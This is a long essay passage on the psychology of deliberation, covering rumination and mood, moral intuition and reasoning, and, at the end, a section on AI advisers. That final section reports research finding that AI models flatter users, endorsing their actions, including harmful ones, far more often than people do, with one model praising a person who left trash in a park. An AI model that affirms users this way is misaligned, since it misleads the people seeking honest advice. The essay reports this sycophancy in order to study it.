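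Self-selection also limits whom the result applies to. The participants had sought out a website that offered to settle their problem with a coin toss, and they presumably saw good arguments on both sides. Levitt's findings don't give someone who is fairly sure she should stay in her job a reason to leave it.

For people who really are undecided, the result is harder to dismiss. If they were undecided because the options were evenly balanced, staying and changing should have turned out about equally well on average. Changing turned out better, which suggests that they had given too much weight to the risks of a change. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major decisions. The difference between Gilbert and Ebert's groups suggests another possible reason why changing turned out better. People who quit usually can't go back, so they may soon start to see the good side of quitting,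 while people who stay can still leave and may keep wondering whether they should.

Levitt didn't assign anyone to think for more or less time, so his study isn't direct evidence that long deliberation does harm. Some participants might have reached the same decision with another week of thought. But delay has consequences, since a person who spends a year wondering whether to leave a job also spends that year in the job. If the arguments haven't changed for months, more thinking is unlikely to help, and Levitt's participants did better on average when something pushed them to change. Franklin had a less random way to stop. He decided once another day or two of thought had brought up nothing new.

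## Dwelling on problems and low mood

Franklin's rule for stopping is hard to follow for someone who keeps returning to the same problem without solving it. Psychologists call this rumination, repetitive and passive thinking about one's distress, its causes and its meaning. Lyubomirsky and Tkach (2004) distinguish it from structured problem solving, because a person who ruminates thinks about how bad she feels without deciding or planning anything.

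Experiments provide fairly good evidence that rumination worsens thinking, but mainly in people who already feel low. These experiments measure mood much more often than decisions.

### Eight minutes of thinking about oneself

The psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema argued in 1987 that people who respond to a low mood by ruminating become more depressed. She and Jannay Morrow later devised the standard laboratory test. As *The Potential of Wearable Sensors for Detecting Cognitive Rumination* describes it, participants work through 45 prompts in eight minutes. They think about such things as what their feelings might mean and how quick or slow their thinking is right now. A control group spends the time picturing things unrelated to themselves. In *The impact of rumination on fibromyalgia pain after physical activity*, these included a large black umbrella and the layout of a typical classroom.

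*Can't Quite Commit* (Ward, Lyubomirsky and colleagues, 2003) explains why the quoted prompts might do harm even though none of them mentions sadness or failure. A low mood makes bad memories easier to recall, so someone who asks herself why she is depressed will tend to think of depressing answers, which lower her mood further. A cheerful person given the same prompts recalls such memories less easily.

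In 1995 Lyubomirsky and Nolen-Hoeksema tested this with students who were dysphoric (in a low mood, though not necessarily clinically depressed) and students who weren't. According to Ward and colleagues, dysphoric students who ruminated interpreted events more pessimistically and expected worse from the future than dysphoric students who distracted themselves by picturing things like umbrellas. They also thought of less effective solutions to problems with other people, particularly when a complex solution was needed. Among students who weren't dysphoric, rumination didn't produce more negative thoughts or a worse mood than distraction.

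Rumination seems to worsen mood, and distraction seems to improve it. *Is Trait Rumination Associated with the Ability to Generate Effective Problem Solving* summarizes several experiments in which dysphoric or depressed people felt worse after eight minutes of rumination and better after distraction. It is less clear how much of the difference in problem solving between the two conditions comes from rumination hurting and how much from distraction helping.

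Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema (2009) asked whether the prompts harm dysphoric students because these students have a lasting tendency to low mood or because they happen to be sad when they arrive at the laboratory. A temporary upset may be enough for rumination to do harm. In *The effects of rumination on mood and intrusive memories*, people watched traumatic film material and then did one of several tasks. Everyone's sadness tended to fade, but those who ruminated were still sadder afterwards than the control group.

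It may be wise to wait a little before thinking over bad news. K. Lira Yoon and Jutta Joormann showed 51 people a sad film and had them ruminate and distract themselves in different orders. UMaine's *Distraction From Negative Feelings Linked to Improved Problem Solving* reports that those who distracted themselves first were better at solving problems, whatever they did next. The study was small, and the results support using distraction to calm down before thinking, which is much more modest advice than Dijksterhuis's.

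### When the prompts have no effect

*Rumination Versus Distraction* found only one failure among published studies using the standard procedure, in which dysphoric people are put in a bad mood and then work through the prompts alone. Some failures have probably gone unpublished, because so few would be unlikely even if the effect is real. If each study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which would be high for small experiments, twenty studies would produce at most one failure only about 7 percent of the time.

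In the recent fibromyalgia study, the prompts changed neither mood nor rumination. *Comparison of State Rumination Induction Procedures and Effects* (Urm, 2025) found no significant effects in an online pilot, but the pilot split 86 people among six groups and could easily have missed a real effect.

*Rumination Versus Distraction* reports a more informative failure to find the effect. It put 135 pairs of friends in a bad mood and then gave them the task. With a friend in the room, people who ruminated ended up in no worse a mood than people who were distracted. A friend's presence may interrupt the rumination, or people may just concentrate less on the prompts when someone else is there. Either way, the harm seems to depend partly on being alone, as Mercier and Sperber might have expected, though nobody asked the friends to argue.

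### Asking why and asking how

The psychologist Edward Watkins thinks that thinking about troubles can help or harm people, depending on how they do it. He distinguishes abstract thinking, about causes, meanings and consequences, from concrete thinking, about what happened and what to do next. *Development and validation of a measure of concrete and abstract thinking* gives "why is this always happening to me?" as an example of abstract thinking and "what can I do next?" as an example of concrete thinking.

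Suppose Hana gave a talk at work that went badly, and she is wondering whether to apply for a better job that involves giving more talks. She could spend the evening asking why this always happens to her. She remembers freezing in a school play and stumbling through an interview, and decides that she can't cope with pressure. She worries that everyone would find out if she got the job, and she doesn't apply.

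Or she could ask how the talk went wrong. The first ten minutes were fine, but then someone asked about a figure she hadn't checked, and she lost her place looking for it. Before the next talk, she could check her figures and have a colleague ask her awkward questions. She could also find out how many talks the new job involves. She would then end the evening with three things to do before the closing date.

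Hana thinks about her failure for the same length of time in both cases. When she thinks about it abstractly, she ends up judging her whole character, which one bad talk can't justify. But if her last six talks had all gone badly, she might need a general explanation, and correcting one figure at a time would let her avoid it.

Watkins and Michelle Moulds tested the idea in 2005 with depressed people. *In the here and now* reports that getting them to focus on themselves more concretely, for example on their experience of how they felt inside, helped them solve social problems better. Distraction doesn't easily explain this, since they were still thinking about themselves. The result also resembles the finding that attending to one's feelings about a poster does less harm than explaining them.

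Comparing abstract with concrete thinking can't show by itself whether abstract thinking does harm or concrete thinking helps. *Why is rumination unhelpful in adolescents?* acknowledges this problem in its two experiments, which had no inactive control group.

The evidence on mood is mixed. *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* describes a study in which 31 students recorded their thoughts and feelings eight times a day for a week. Dwelling on themselves was associated with feeling bad only when their thinking was abstract. But in *The effects of analytical and experiential rumination on autobiographical memory specificity*, 33 people who had recovered from depression felt about the same after either kind of thinking. Two meta-analyses in *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* (2022) found that abstract thinking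 slightly weakened basic emotions (by 0.2 standard deviations) and had no clear effect on more complex ones, which weighs against a general claim that abstract thinking makes people feel worse. Watkins's claim is safer if limited to low or recently upset people thinking about their own problems.

### Training people to think concretely

If abstract thinking contributes to low mood, teaching people to think concretely should relieve it. In *Concreteness training reduces dysphoria*, Watkins and Moberly (2009) recruited people who had scored high on a depression questionnaire two weeks in a row. All of them learned relaxation exercises, and a randomly chosen half also practised thinking about emotional events in specific detail. Both groups practised with recordings every day for a week. Depressive symptoms fell more in the group that also trained in concrete thinking. But that group did more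 exercises in total and may have expected more benefit from them, and the study was only a pilot.

Rumination-focused cognitive behavioural therapy makes fuller use of the idea. *A parallel-group randomized controlled trial of a culturally adapted, rumination-focused cognitive-behavioral therapy* describes clients tracking when they ruminate and what sets it off. They then practise doing something else at those moments, such as thinking concretely, being kinder to themselves or becoming absorbed in an activity. The therapist pays less attention to whether a particular gloomy thought is true.

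Cook and Watkins (2016) report in *Guided, internet-based, rumination-focused cognitive behavioural therapy (i-RFCBT) versus a no-intervention control* that rumination-focused therapy reduced symptoms and relapse in an earlier randomized trial of patients who had not fully recovered from depression. According to the Japanese trial's review of the evidence, meta-analyses have found that therapies aimed at repetitive negative thinking are at least as effective as general cognitive behavioural therapy, and that people whose repetitive thinking decreased more also improved more.

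These are the longest-lasting benefits in this line of research, and they matter more to patients than a mood rating taken after eight minutes. But they are weaker evidence about why rumination does harm. The therapy changes several habits at once, so its success doesn't show that concrete thinking was the part that worked. People whose depression lifts for some other reason will probably also ruminate less, which would explain why rumination and depression improve together.

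### Brooding and reflective pondering

Researchers typically measure rumination with a questionnaire about how often people do 22 things when they feel sad or depressed. Some of these, such as thinking about how sad they feel, are close to being symptoms of depression. Depressed people would therefore score high even if rumination did nothing to cause depression.

*Rumination Reconsidered* (Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema, 2003) removed the 12 items that overlapped with a depression questionnaire. The other ten split into two groups of five, named brooding and reflective pondering. Brooding includes thinking "Why can't I handle things better?" and wishing a recent situation had gone better. Reflective pondering includes writing down one's thoughts and analysing them.

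Interviewers questioned 1,130 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area twice, a year apart. The table gives the correlations between the adults' answers at the first interview and their depression scores.

| | Depression at the first interview | Depression a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Brooding | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Reflective pondering | 0.12 | 0.08 |

So overlapping questions alone don't explain the link between brooding and depression. Treynor and colleagues then fitted a model that adjusted for people's initial depression. Brooding still predicted slightly more depression a year later (a standardized coefficient of 0.16), while pondering predicted slightly less (−0.06). They suggest that pondering may accompany distress at first but help in the long run, perhaps because it helps people solve their problems.

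The evidence for that benefit is weak. The coefficient is tiny, and it is negative only after adjustment for brooding and earlier depression. In the raw figures, people who pondered more were slightly more depressed a year later. People who were more depressed at the first interview also brooded and pondered more a year later, even after adjustment for how much they had done so before. Depression and rumination therefore seem to increase each other. Chronic strain may increase both, and people under it did brood somewhat more.

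Later data support the distinction between brooding and pondering, but not a firm claim that pondering is good for people. *How do Rumination and Social Problem Solving Intensify Depression?* reports that in several studies lasting six months to a year, brooding predicted more depression later, while pondering predicted less or made no difference, though it also cites an exception. Stade and Ruscio (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between worry and rumination*, found that worry's correlation with pondering was only 0.28, lower than its correlation with rumination in general. But PsyPost reported a meta-analysis by Wang He and Jun Gan, which covered self-reflection more broadly, under the headline *Too much self-reflection is linked to anxiety and depression, not happiness*. People who brood more also tend to ponder more (the correlation was 0.37 in the Bay Area), so in studies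 that don't separate the two, the effects of brooding may look like effects of pondering.

Pondering looks fairly harmless, which is also a difficulty for Watkins. Three of its five items on the questionnaire involve trying to understand why one is depressed or feels a certain way, the kind of question he considers harmful. Perhaps the word "why" matters less than whether a person expects to find an answer. Someone who asks "Why can't I handle things better?" is usually complaining, but someone who tries to work out why last week was so bad might discover that she slept only four hours a night.

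### Watching oneself from across the room

The psychologists Ethan Kross and Özlem Ayduk think people can safely ask why they felt as they did if they first step back from the event. In self-distancing, a person replays the event as an observer would see it, with herself in the scene, and asks why the person she sees felt that way. *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences* compares this theory with Watkins's. Watkins would advise Hana to ask a different question, while Kross and Ayduk would advise her to ask the same question from an observer's viewpoint. If she pictured her talk from the back of the room, she might see a speaker lose her place for twenty seconds while half the audience looked at their phones.

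Stepping back from a bad experience while thinking about it has a small average benefit. *The effectiveness of self-distanced versus self-immersed reflections among adults* (2022) pooled 25 experiments in which 2,397 people thought about something bad that had happened to them, and found that those who stepped back did better by 0.19 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had stepped back would be doing better about 55 times in 100. A broader meta-analysis of 48 studies found that distancing reduced emotion by 0.26 (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.36).

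Kucuktas and St Jacques (2024) pooled 49 results on memories and got almost the same figure, 0.255. Emotion fell when people switched from seeing an event through their own eyes to seeing it as an observer, but not when they switched the other way, so a change of viewpoint alone can't explain the effect.

The proposed explanation has less support. Kross and Ayduk hold that distance leads people to recount an event less and to reconstrue (reinterpret) it more. In *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, about 380 people thought about an everyday negative event. Those told to step back felt more distant from it (3.68 versus 3.01). But they reconstrued it no more than the others, and they recounted it slightly more, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

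People can also feel calmer about a problem without handling it well. Hana may feel better after picturing the phones, but if she forgets about the unchecked figure, her next talk may go wrong in the same way.

### What rumination does to decisions

Pessimistic expectations can change a decision without changing what a person cares about. Suppose Hana rates her present job at 5 out of 10. She thinks the new one would be an 8 if it went well and a 3 if it didn't, and on an ordinary day she gives it a 60 percent chance of going well:

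New job: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0

After an evening of asking what is wrong with her, she puts the chance at 30 percent:

New job: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5

Now she stays in her present job. The proposed problem in the poster and jam studies was a shift in how people weighted attributes, but here her weights are the same and only her forecast has changed. She already knows what her present job is like, so gloom mostly lowers her forecast for the unfamiliar one. If it lowered both forecasts equally, her ranking would stay the same. This is an inference from the 1995 experiments, which measured students' expectations but did not test this effect in real choices. Her gloomier forecast could also be more accurate, if she is normally too optimistic.

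Ward and colleagues describe two other experiments with measures closer to behaviour. In the 1993 experiment, moderately depressed people who had ruminated were less keen to do pleasant activities than those who had been distracted, even though they recognized the activities would cheer them up. In the 1999 experiment, participants listed their three biggest problems and suggested solutions. Those who had ruminated thought their solutions would work but seemed less likely to carry them out. By the standard of whether preferences predict behaviour, rumination did harm here, because people were less inclined to do what they thought would help.

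In their own studies, Ward and colleagues looked at commitment to plans. They selected 70 University of Michigan students who scored in the top or bottom tenth on a short rumination questionnaire and asked each to propose, on video, a new system for student housing. Ten of the 35 ruminators said they needed more time to work out their plan, compared with one of the 35 others. The ruminators were also less satisfied with their plans and less willing to commit to them, but only if they lived off campus. In a second study, 69 students proposed changes to the curriculum. On a seven-point scale combining satisfaction, confidence and commitment, ruminators averaged 4.09 and the others 4.73.

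Differences in mood on the day didn't explain these gaps. But the researchers selected people who habitually ruminate instead of making people ruminate, so some other trait could be responsible, as with the job seekers who wanted the best. They also didn't assess how good the plans were. A student who has improvised a housing policy for more than 25,000 undergraduates in about five minutes has good reason to want more time, and the confident students may have been wrong to be confident.

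Delay is a better sign of trouble when further thought isn't producing anything useful, but people who ruminate seem to be poor judges of whether it is. In the 1993 research, depressed people who had ruminated believed they were gaining more insight into their problems than those who had been distracted, but their insights were usually negative and ineffectual. Franklin's rule won't stop people who keep feeling that they have understood something important.

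## Moral reasons that justify a verdict and moral reasons that change it

Students who wrote down why they liked a poster often came to want a different one. But according to the best-known theory of moral judgment, people reach a moral verdict within moments, and giving reasons afterward usually doesn't change it. If so, someone who thinks over a moral question alone will mostly become surer of what she already felt.

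### Six links between intuition and argument

In the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife. He graded how sophisticated their reasoning was and assumed that this reasoning produced their verdicts. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that it usually doesn't. He proposed that a person feels approval or disapproval at once and then looks for arguments, as a lawyer does for a client.

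Haidt called this the social intuitionist model, and it has six links. Suppose Amira hears that a neighbour has read his teenage daughter's diary. It immediately strikes her as wrong (intuitive judgment). When someone asks her why, she looks for reasons to support her judgment and mentions privacy and trust (post hoc reasoning). She gives the same reasons to her husband, who pictures the girl finding out and becomes indignant too (reasoned persuasion). Haidt thinks such arguments work mainly by giving the listener a new feeling. Her husband might also have agreed just because she disapproved (social persuasion).

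The other two links involve private thought, and Haidt expects them to matter less often. In reasoned judgment, Amira might reason that parents are allowed to look for signs of danger and conclude, against her first reaction, that the neighbour did nothing wrong. In private reflection, she might imagine being the father after weeks of his daughter's silence and feel a sympathy that competes with her disapproval.

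In one experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, either "take" or "often". Participants then condemned the characters in short stories more harshly if the story contained their word. An irrelevant feeling can make a verdict more severe. But the stories were already somewhat disgusting, so the pang may only have strengthened disapproval that had other causes.

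Other evidence is ambiguous. People who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception. Kohlberg's successors thought this belief was the reason for the verdict, while Haidt replied that people may feel abortion is wrong and adopt the belief to support that feeling. The correlation doesn't show which comes first. Haidt also drew much of his case from research outside morality, and he offered his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

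### Julie and Mark

The most famous support for the model comes from interviews about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy told the story to 31 students at the University of Virginia. Most said at once that it was wrong. When students mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception and had suffered no emotional damage. Many ended up saying that they couldn't explain it but knew it was wrong.

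Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, which means stubbornly keeping a moral judgment while puzzled to find no reasons for it. Of the 31 students, 20 percent (about six) accepted what the siblings did at the start, and 32 percent (about ten) did by the end. So even in this study, roughly four of the 25 who had condemned the siblings seem to have changed their minds after a short argument with a stranger.

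In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) explained the rest by proposing that the students had a reason, which was that they didn't believe the story. Another 24 students rated how believable its details were from 0 to 100. On average, they gave 83 to the siblings keeping their secret, but only 25 to their relationship being unharmed and 20 to no one suffering bad consequences.

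Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. None of those who heard the counterarguments changed their verdict, but they dropped most of their reasons, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. By the usual signs they were dumbfounded, yet all 21 still doubted that the siblings could escape bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the conflict, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

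Some students had also given reasons that the counterarguments didn't refute, such as that the siblings *could* have been hurt. Someone who condemns drunk driving doesn't have to withdraw her objection when she learns that the driver got home safely. But the students tended to drop these reasons too.

To count dumbfounded people more strictly, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students several times over a semester. Only 14 both accepted that the act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Ten of the 14 approved of what the siblings did, and the researchers interviewed the other four. One changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one said he had only been reporting what most people think, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

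### How many people are really dumbfounded

McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that one's judgment rests on it. Suppose Pat turns down a swim because getting dry again is too much trouble. His friend adds that a surfing contest will have filled the beach, and Pat says "exactly", though the crowd had nothing to do with his decision. Royzman and colleagues would count him as having acted on his friend's reason. Royzman's team also reduced the number of dumbfounded students from four to one by confronting them with their inconsistencies, which is itself a form of social pressure.

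McHugh and colleagues therefore asked 110 people to write down the reasons for their verdict in their own words, before asking whether they believed the act was harmless. Participants had already seen the statement that breaking a moral norm is wrong even if nobody is hurt, which may have suggested that reason to some. Participants then read counterarguments on a screen and chose among three answers: that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could say why, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The number who count as dumbfounded depends on which participants the researchers exclude for having a reason.

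| Who is excluded | People left | Chose "can't think of a reason" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 110 | 20 (18%) |
| Anyone who agreed with a reason based on harm or norms | 14 | 0 |
| Only people who agreed with such a reason and had also written it down | 52 | 8 (15%) |

The middle rule, Royzman and colleagues' own, looks too strict. Of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour, 12 agreed with a principle that should have led them to condemn it, so agreeing with the principle hadn't determined their verdict. The last rule may be too lenient, because someone who types one reason may hold others that she didn't type. In their second study, McHugh and colleagues also checked whether people applied the harm principle to other cases. Few people stated the principle, agreed with it and also applied it consistently.

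Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but much less common than the first interviews suggested. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, had found rates of 16 and 20 percent in computer tasks, or 24 and 32 percent if they included people who just declared the act wrong. In the later study, 68 of the 110 people said they could give a reason. Royzman's view gets some support from the 14 people in the middle row, who had neither reason to condemn the siblings. Ten of them saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour, the same proportion as among his own 14.

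That still doesn't show that the reasons came first. Royzman and colleagues concede that people may decide an act is wrong and then infer that it must do harm. But they found that students' doubts about the siblings' relationship predicted condemnation, and that disgust no longer did once they controlled for those doubts. In Haidt's earlier studies of offensive but harmless acts, by contrast, emotional reactions predicted verdicts better than beliefs about harm did.

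Haidt had proposed an experiment that could separate the two accounts better than a correlation can. If reasoning only justifies verdicts, then distracting people should make their reasons worse without changing their verdicts. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a 2008 chapter in which Haidt and Bjorklund report that giving people something else to keep in mind made dumbfounding more common but didn't change their judgments. This supports the model, although distraction also wouldn't change a verdict that someone had reasoned out long ago.

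Whether people can find reasons also depends on the question they are asked. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when they had to justify a judgment about the person who committed a harmless but offensive act than when they had to justify a judgment about the act. People who couldn't justify condemning the act may have had a reason that concerned the person's character. Even someone who can't state any reason may have a good one. The neonatal nurses who sensed an infection couldn't explain their hunches at first, but blood tests proved them right.

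### Defending the opposite view

Researchers can show more directly that people make up reasons by asking them to explain a verdict they never gave. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg did this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 people in Sweden a survey on a clipboard and asked them to rate statements, for example that governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a hidden patch of glue pulled off part of the survey, so that two of the statements now said the opposite while the participants' ratings stayed the same. The researchers then asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

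Participants missed most of the reversals, a failure called choice blindness, and 69 percent missed at least one of the two. About half argued without reservation for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. A polite participant might assume she had misread a statement and play along, but politeness is a weaker explanation for fluent arguments. The experiment shows that people can sincerely defend a view that their reasons did not produce, but not that their original views had no reasons behind them.

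The arguments also affected what people thought later. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues reversed some of people's answers about political issues and asked only part of the group to argue for the reversed answers. Attitudes moved towards the false answers and were still different a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for them. This resembles what happened to the students who explained their likes. People gave reasons for a verdict they hadn't reached, and those reasons then changed their actual view, but they had learned nothing that made the new view better.

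Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether trained philosophers do better in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), using cases that most of them know well. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think diverting the trolley is more acceptable than pushing the man. Many philosophers explain the difference with the doctrine of double effect, according to which harming someone as a means to an end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect.

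Philosophers who considered the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike, and the order affected them about as much as it affected other people. When the researchers then asked about general principles, the order of the cases had substantially shifted which ones the philosophers endorsed. Some of them seem to have adjusted the principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

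In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the test with a delay during which they encouraged people to consider other versions of the case. Neither the delay, nor expertise on the issue, nor having had a stable opinion about it beforehand reduced the order effect. A short pause during a survey isn't much like writing a book on ethics, but these philosophers had presumably done most of their thinking before they took part. The order in which someone reads two cases has no bearing on which acts are right, so the shift shows that there was a mistake, as the decoy effect does, but not which verdict was mistaken.

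### Puzzles before dilemmas

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene reported in 2012 that getting people to reflect changed their moral verdicts. They prompted reflection with three puzzles that have tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. Half the participants solved the puzzles before judging three dilemmas, and half solved them afterwards. In one dilemma, a submarine doesn't have enough oxygen for everyone, and the captain can save his crew only by shooting a sailor who is already dying.

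Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, collects the results of this experiment and three attempts to repeat it. The table shows how acceptable people found such killings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Study | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (92 people) | 3.77 | 3.25 | 0.05 |
| Paxton and colleagues, 2014, another dilemma (17 people) | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.04 |
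| Attie and Knobe, 2017 (298 people) | 3.19 | 2.99 | 0.24 |
| Fereday, 2019 (84 people) | 3.54 | 3.66 | 0.72 |

The largest study deserves the most weight. It found a difference of 0.20 points, or about 0.13 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval roughly −0.10 to 0.36), which is compatible with a small effect but not with the original estimate of 0.43. The only successful replication had 17 participants. In the original experiment, people who solved more puzzles also found the killings more acceptable, but only if they had done the puzzles first. Neither of the two larger replications found a clear link of this kind.

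The puzzles may have stopped prompting reflection because most of Fereday's participants had seen them before, and a person who remembers that the ball costs five cents doesn't have to reflect. So the failures are stronger evidence against this way of inducing reflection than against an effect of reflection itself. In a second experiment, Paxton and colleagues returned to Julie and Mark and gave people either a strong or a weak argument in the siblings' defence. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only among people who had extra time to think. One would expect this if they were weighing the argument, though the companion experiment's record is a reason for caution.

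### A counterexample and a class on eating meat

Studies that gave people something specific to think about provide better evidence of revision. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel asked people how far they agreed that, when lives are at stake, one should do whatever saves the most. Most agreed strongly. Participants then considered a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for his organs, which nearly everyone rejects. Afterwards they agreed less with the principle, and the change lasted several hours.

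Haidt could fairly cite this result as support for his view, because a strong intuition about the surgeon overrode the principle. But participants also had to notice the conflict, and they responded by partly giving up a general belief they had held a few minutes earlier. If they had been reasoning only to defend what they already thought, they could have called the surgeon a special case and kept the principle.

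In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether argument changes what people do. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes in a small group. Later, 43 percent of the students in the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent in the charity group.

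The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 percent among those who had studied charity. Students might have answered a questionnaire to please their teachers, but they had much less reason to choose their lunch to please a researcher.

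It's unclear from the study what changed their behaviour. The video may have upset them, or they may have followed classmates who had stopped ordering burgers. In a follow-up, the same researchers had all the students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism, but showed only half of them a film with footage of factory farms. Opinions shifted about as much without the film as with it. So upsetting pictures don't seem to have been necessary to change opinions, though a written argument can also make readers imagine caged animals.

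### From late reasons to useless reflection

In presenting the social intuitionist model, Haidt doesn't argue that moral reflection can't improve anyone's judgment. A sceptic could draw that conclusion from the model by arguing that moral verdicts come quickly, that the reasons people give afterwards didn't produce them, and that reasoning therefore doesn't change verdicts. Every step after the claim about speed, including the conclusion, is weaker than it looks.

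The speed of moral verdicts is not much in doubt. But the philosopher Peter Railton argued in a 2014 reply to Haidt that intuitions come from a capacity for learning that is sensitive to evidence, so a quick verdict may reflect what a person has experienced and worked out before. For example, someone who was convinced by an argument years ago that eating meat is wrong may now feel queasy within half a second of seeing a steak.

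Railton's reply is more convincing for some intuitions than for others. A child who says something cruel sees at once that her friend is crying, and she has many chances to learn from such moments, which comes close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. A voter gets no such correction for his feelings about immigration. Learning an intuition from experience also doesn't make it right. Haidt describes how children in the Indian state of Orissa learn, from daily habits at home and at the temple, that some spaces are pure and must be kept so. As adults, they find it easy to see as self-evident the ideas about sacredness that an American visitor knows only as facts about local custom. Both learned from experience, but what they learned to feel depended on where they grew up.

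Experiments on hypnosis and choice blindness show that people's stated reasons sometimes didn't produce their verdict, but in both cases the experimenters had tampered with the verdict. In ordinary cases, most people who condemn Julie and Mark have reasons that fit their verdict, and nobody has shown whether the reasons or the verdict came first.

Even if people always reached a moral verdict before thinking of reasons, those reasons could still affect their later verdicts, as the philosophy students' lunches suggest.

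Haidt expects most of this influence to pass between people. Four of his six links involve reasoning, and he thinks three of them can change a moral judgment. The most important of these is reasoned persuasion, in which one person's after-the-fact arguments change another person's intuitions. He recommends discussing hard cases with wise, open-minded people who will bring up intuitions that conflict with one's own, much as Mercier and Sperber recommend arguing with someone who disagrees. A loyal friend or AI system that approves of whatever one did won't bring up those intuitions. But when two people start with strong and opposite feelings, Haidt expects argument to achieve little and possibly to drive them further apart.

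The last step, showing that a change in moral judgment is an improvement, is the hardest to test. Argument reduced people's support for saving the most lives in one study and reduced their purchases of meat in another. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences for everyone, might say the first change was for the worse and the second for the better. Someone who thinks animals have no moral standing might say the opposite. Haidt says his claims are about how people make moral judgments, not how they ought to. He cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron showing that following moral intuitions on matters such as public health can have disastrous results.

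### When a moral judgment is worse

Whether a student still likes her poster weeks later is a sensible test of her choice, because she is the one who has to look at it. Suppose instead that a landlord, Viktor, is deciding whether to evict a family that is two months behind on rent. He thinks it over, finds several good reasons to go ahead, and is content with his decision a month later. His contentment is almost no evidence of whether he was right, because the family suffers the consequences. Guilt could even be a sign that his judgment had improved since the decision.

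Other standards for judging preferences have similar problems. A moral view may be stable only because the person holding it is stubborn. Viktor could make his views predict his behaviour perfectly by deciding that tenants deserve no consideration. Agreement with experts is weaker evidence that a view is right when the experts' verdicts depend on which trolley case they read first. There is also no agreed list of right answers to check his views against.

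Researchers can still detect some mistakes without one. Viktor may be wrong about the facts, for instance if he believes the family has somewhere else to go. He may be inconsistent, if he would call the same eviction heartless when another landlord did it. Or something irrelevant may have swayed him, such as having just read about a tenant who wrecked a flat. Researchers can test whether reflection makes such errors more or less common. But Viktor could avoid all of them and still care too little about the family, and no experiment can measure how much he ought to care without assuming an answer.

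## AI advisers that agree or disagree with the user

People can now ask an AI system to question their decisions at any hour. It could raise objections that, according to Mercier and Sperber, people rarely think of alone. But AI systems also tend to flatter or agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy.

Two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how much harm AI advisers do by agreeing with users. In one, people who discussed a quarrel with an AI that agreed with them ended up more certain that they were in the right than people whose AI disapproved. In the other, a mildly sycophantic AI moved people away from their first inclination.

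### How often AI models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 AI models three sets of messages in which people described something they had done or were thinking of doing. Another model then labelled the replies. The main measure was

endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the action / replies that explicitly affirm or reject it

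| Messages | Human rate | Average model rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose author other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | not measured | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarize this as AI affirming users "49% more often" than people do. The figure seems to be in percentage points, since 49 is the average of the three gaps of 48 (87 minus 39), 51 and 47 points.

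One of the Reddit posts came from someone who had left bags of trash hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human commenter explained that visitors to such a park are meant to take their trash home. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

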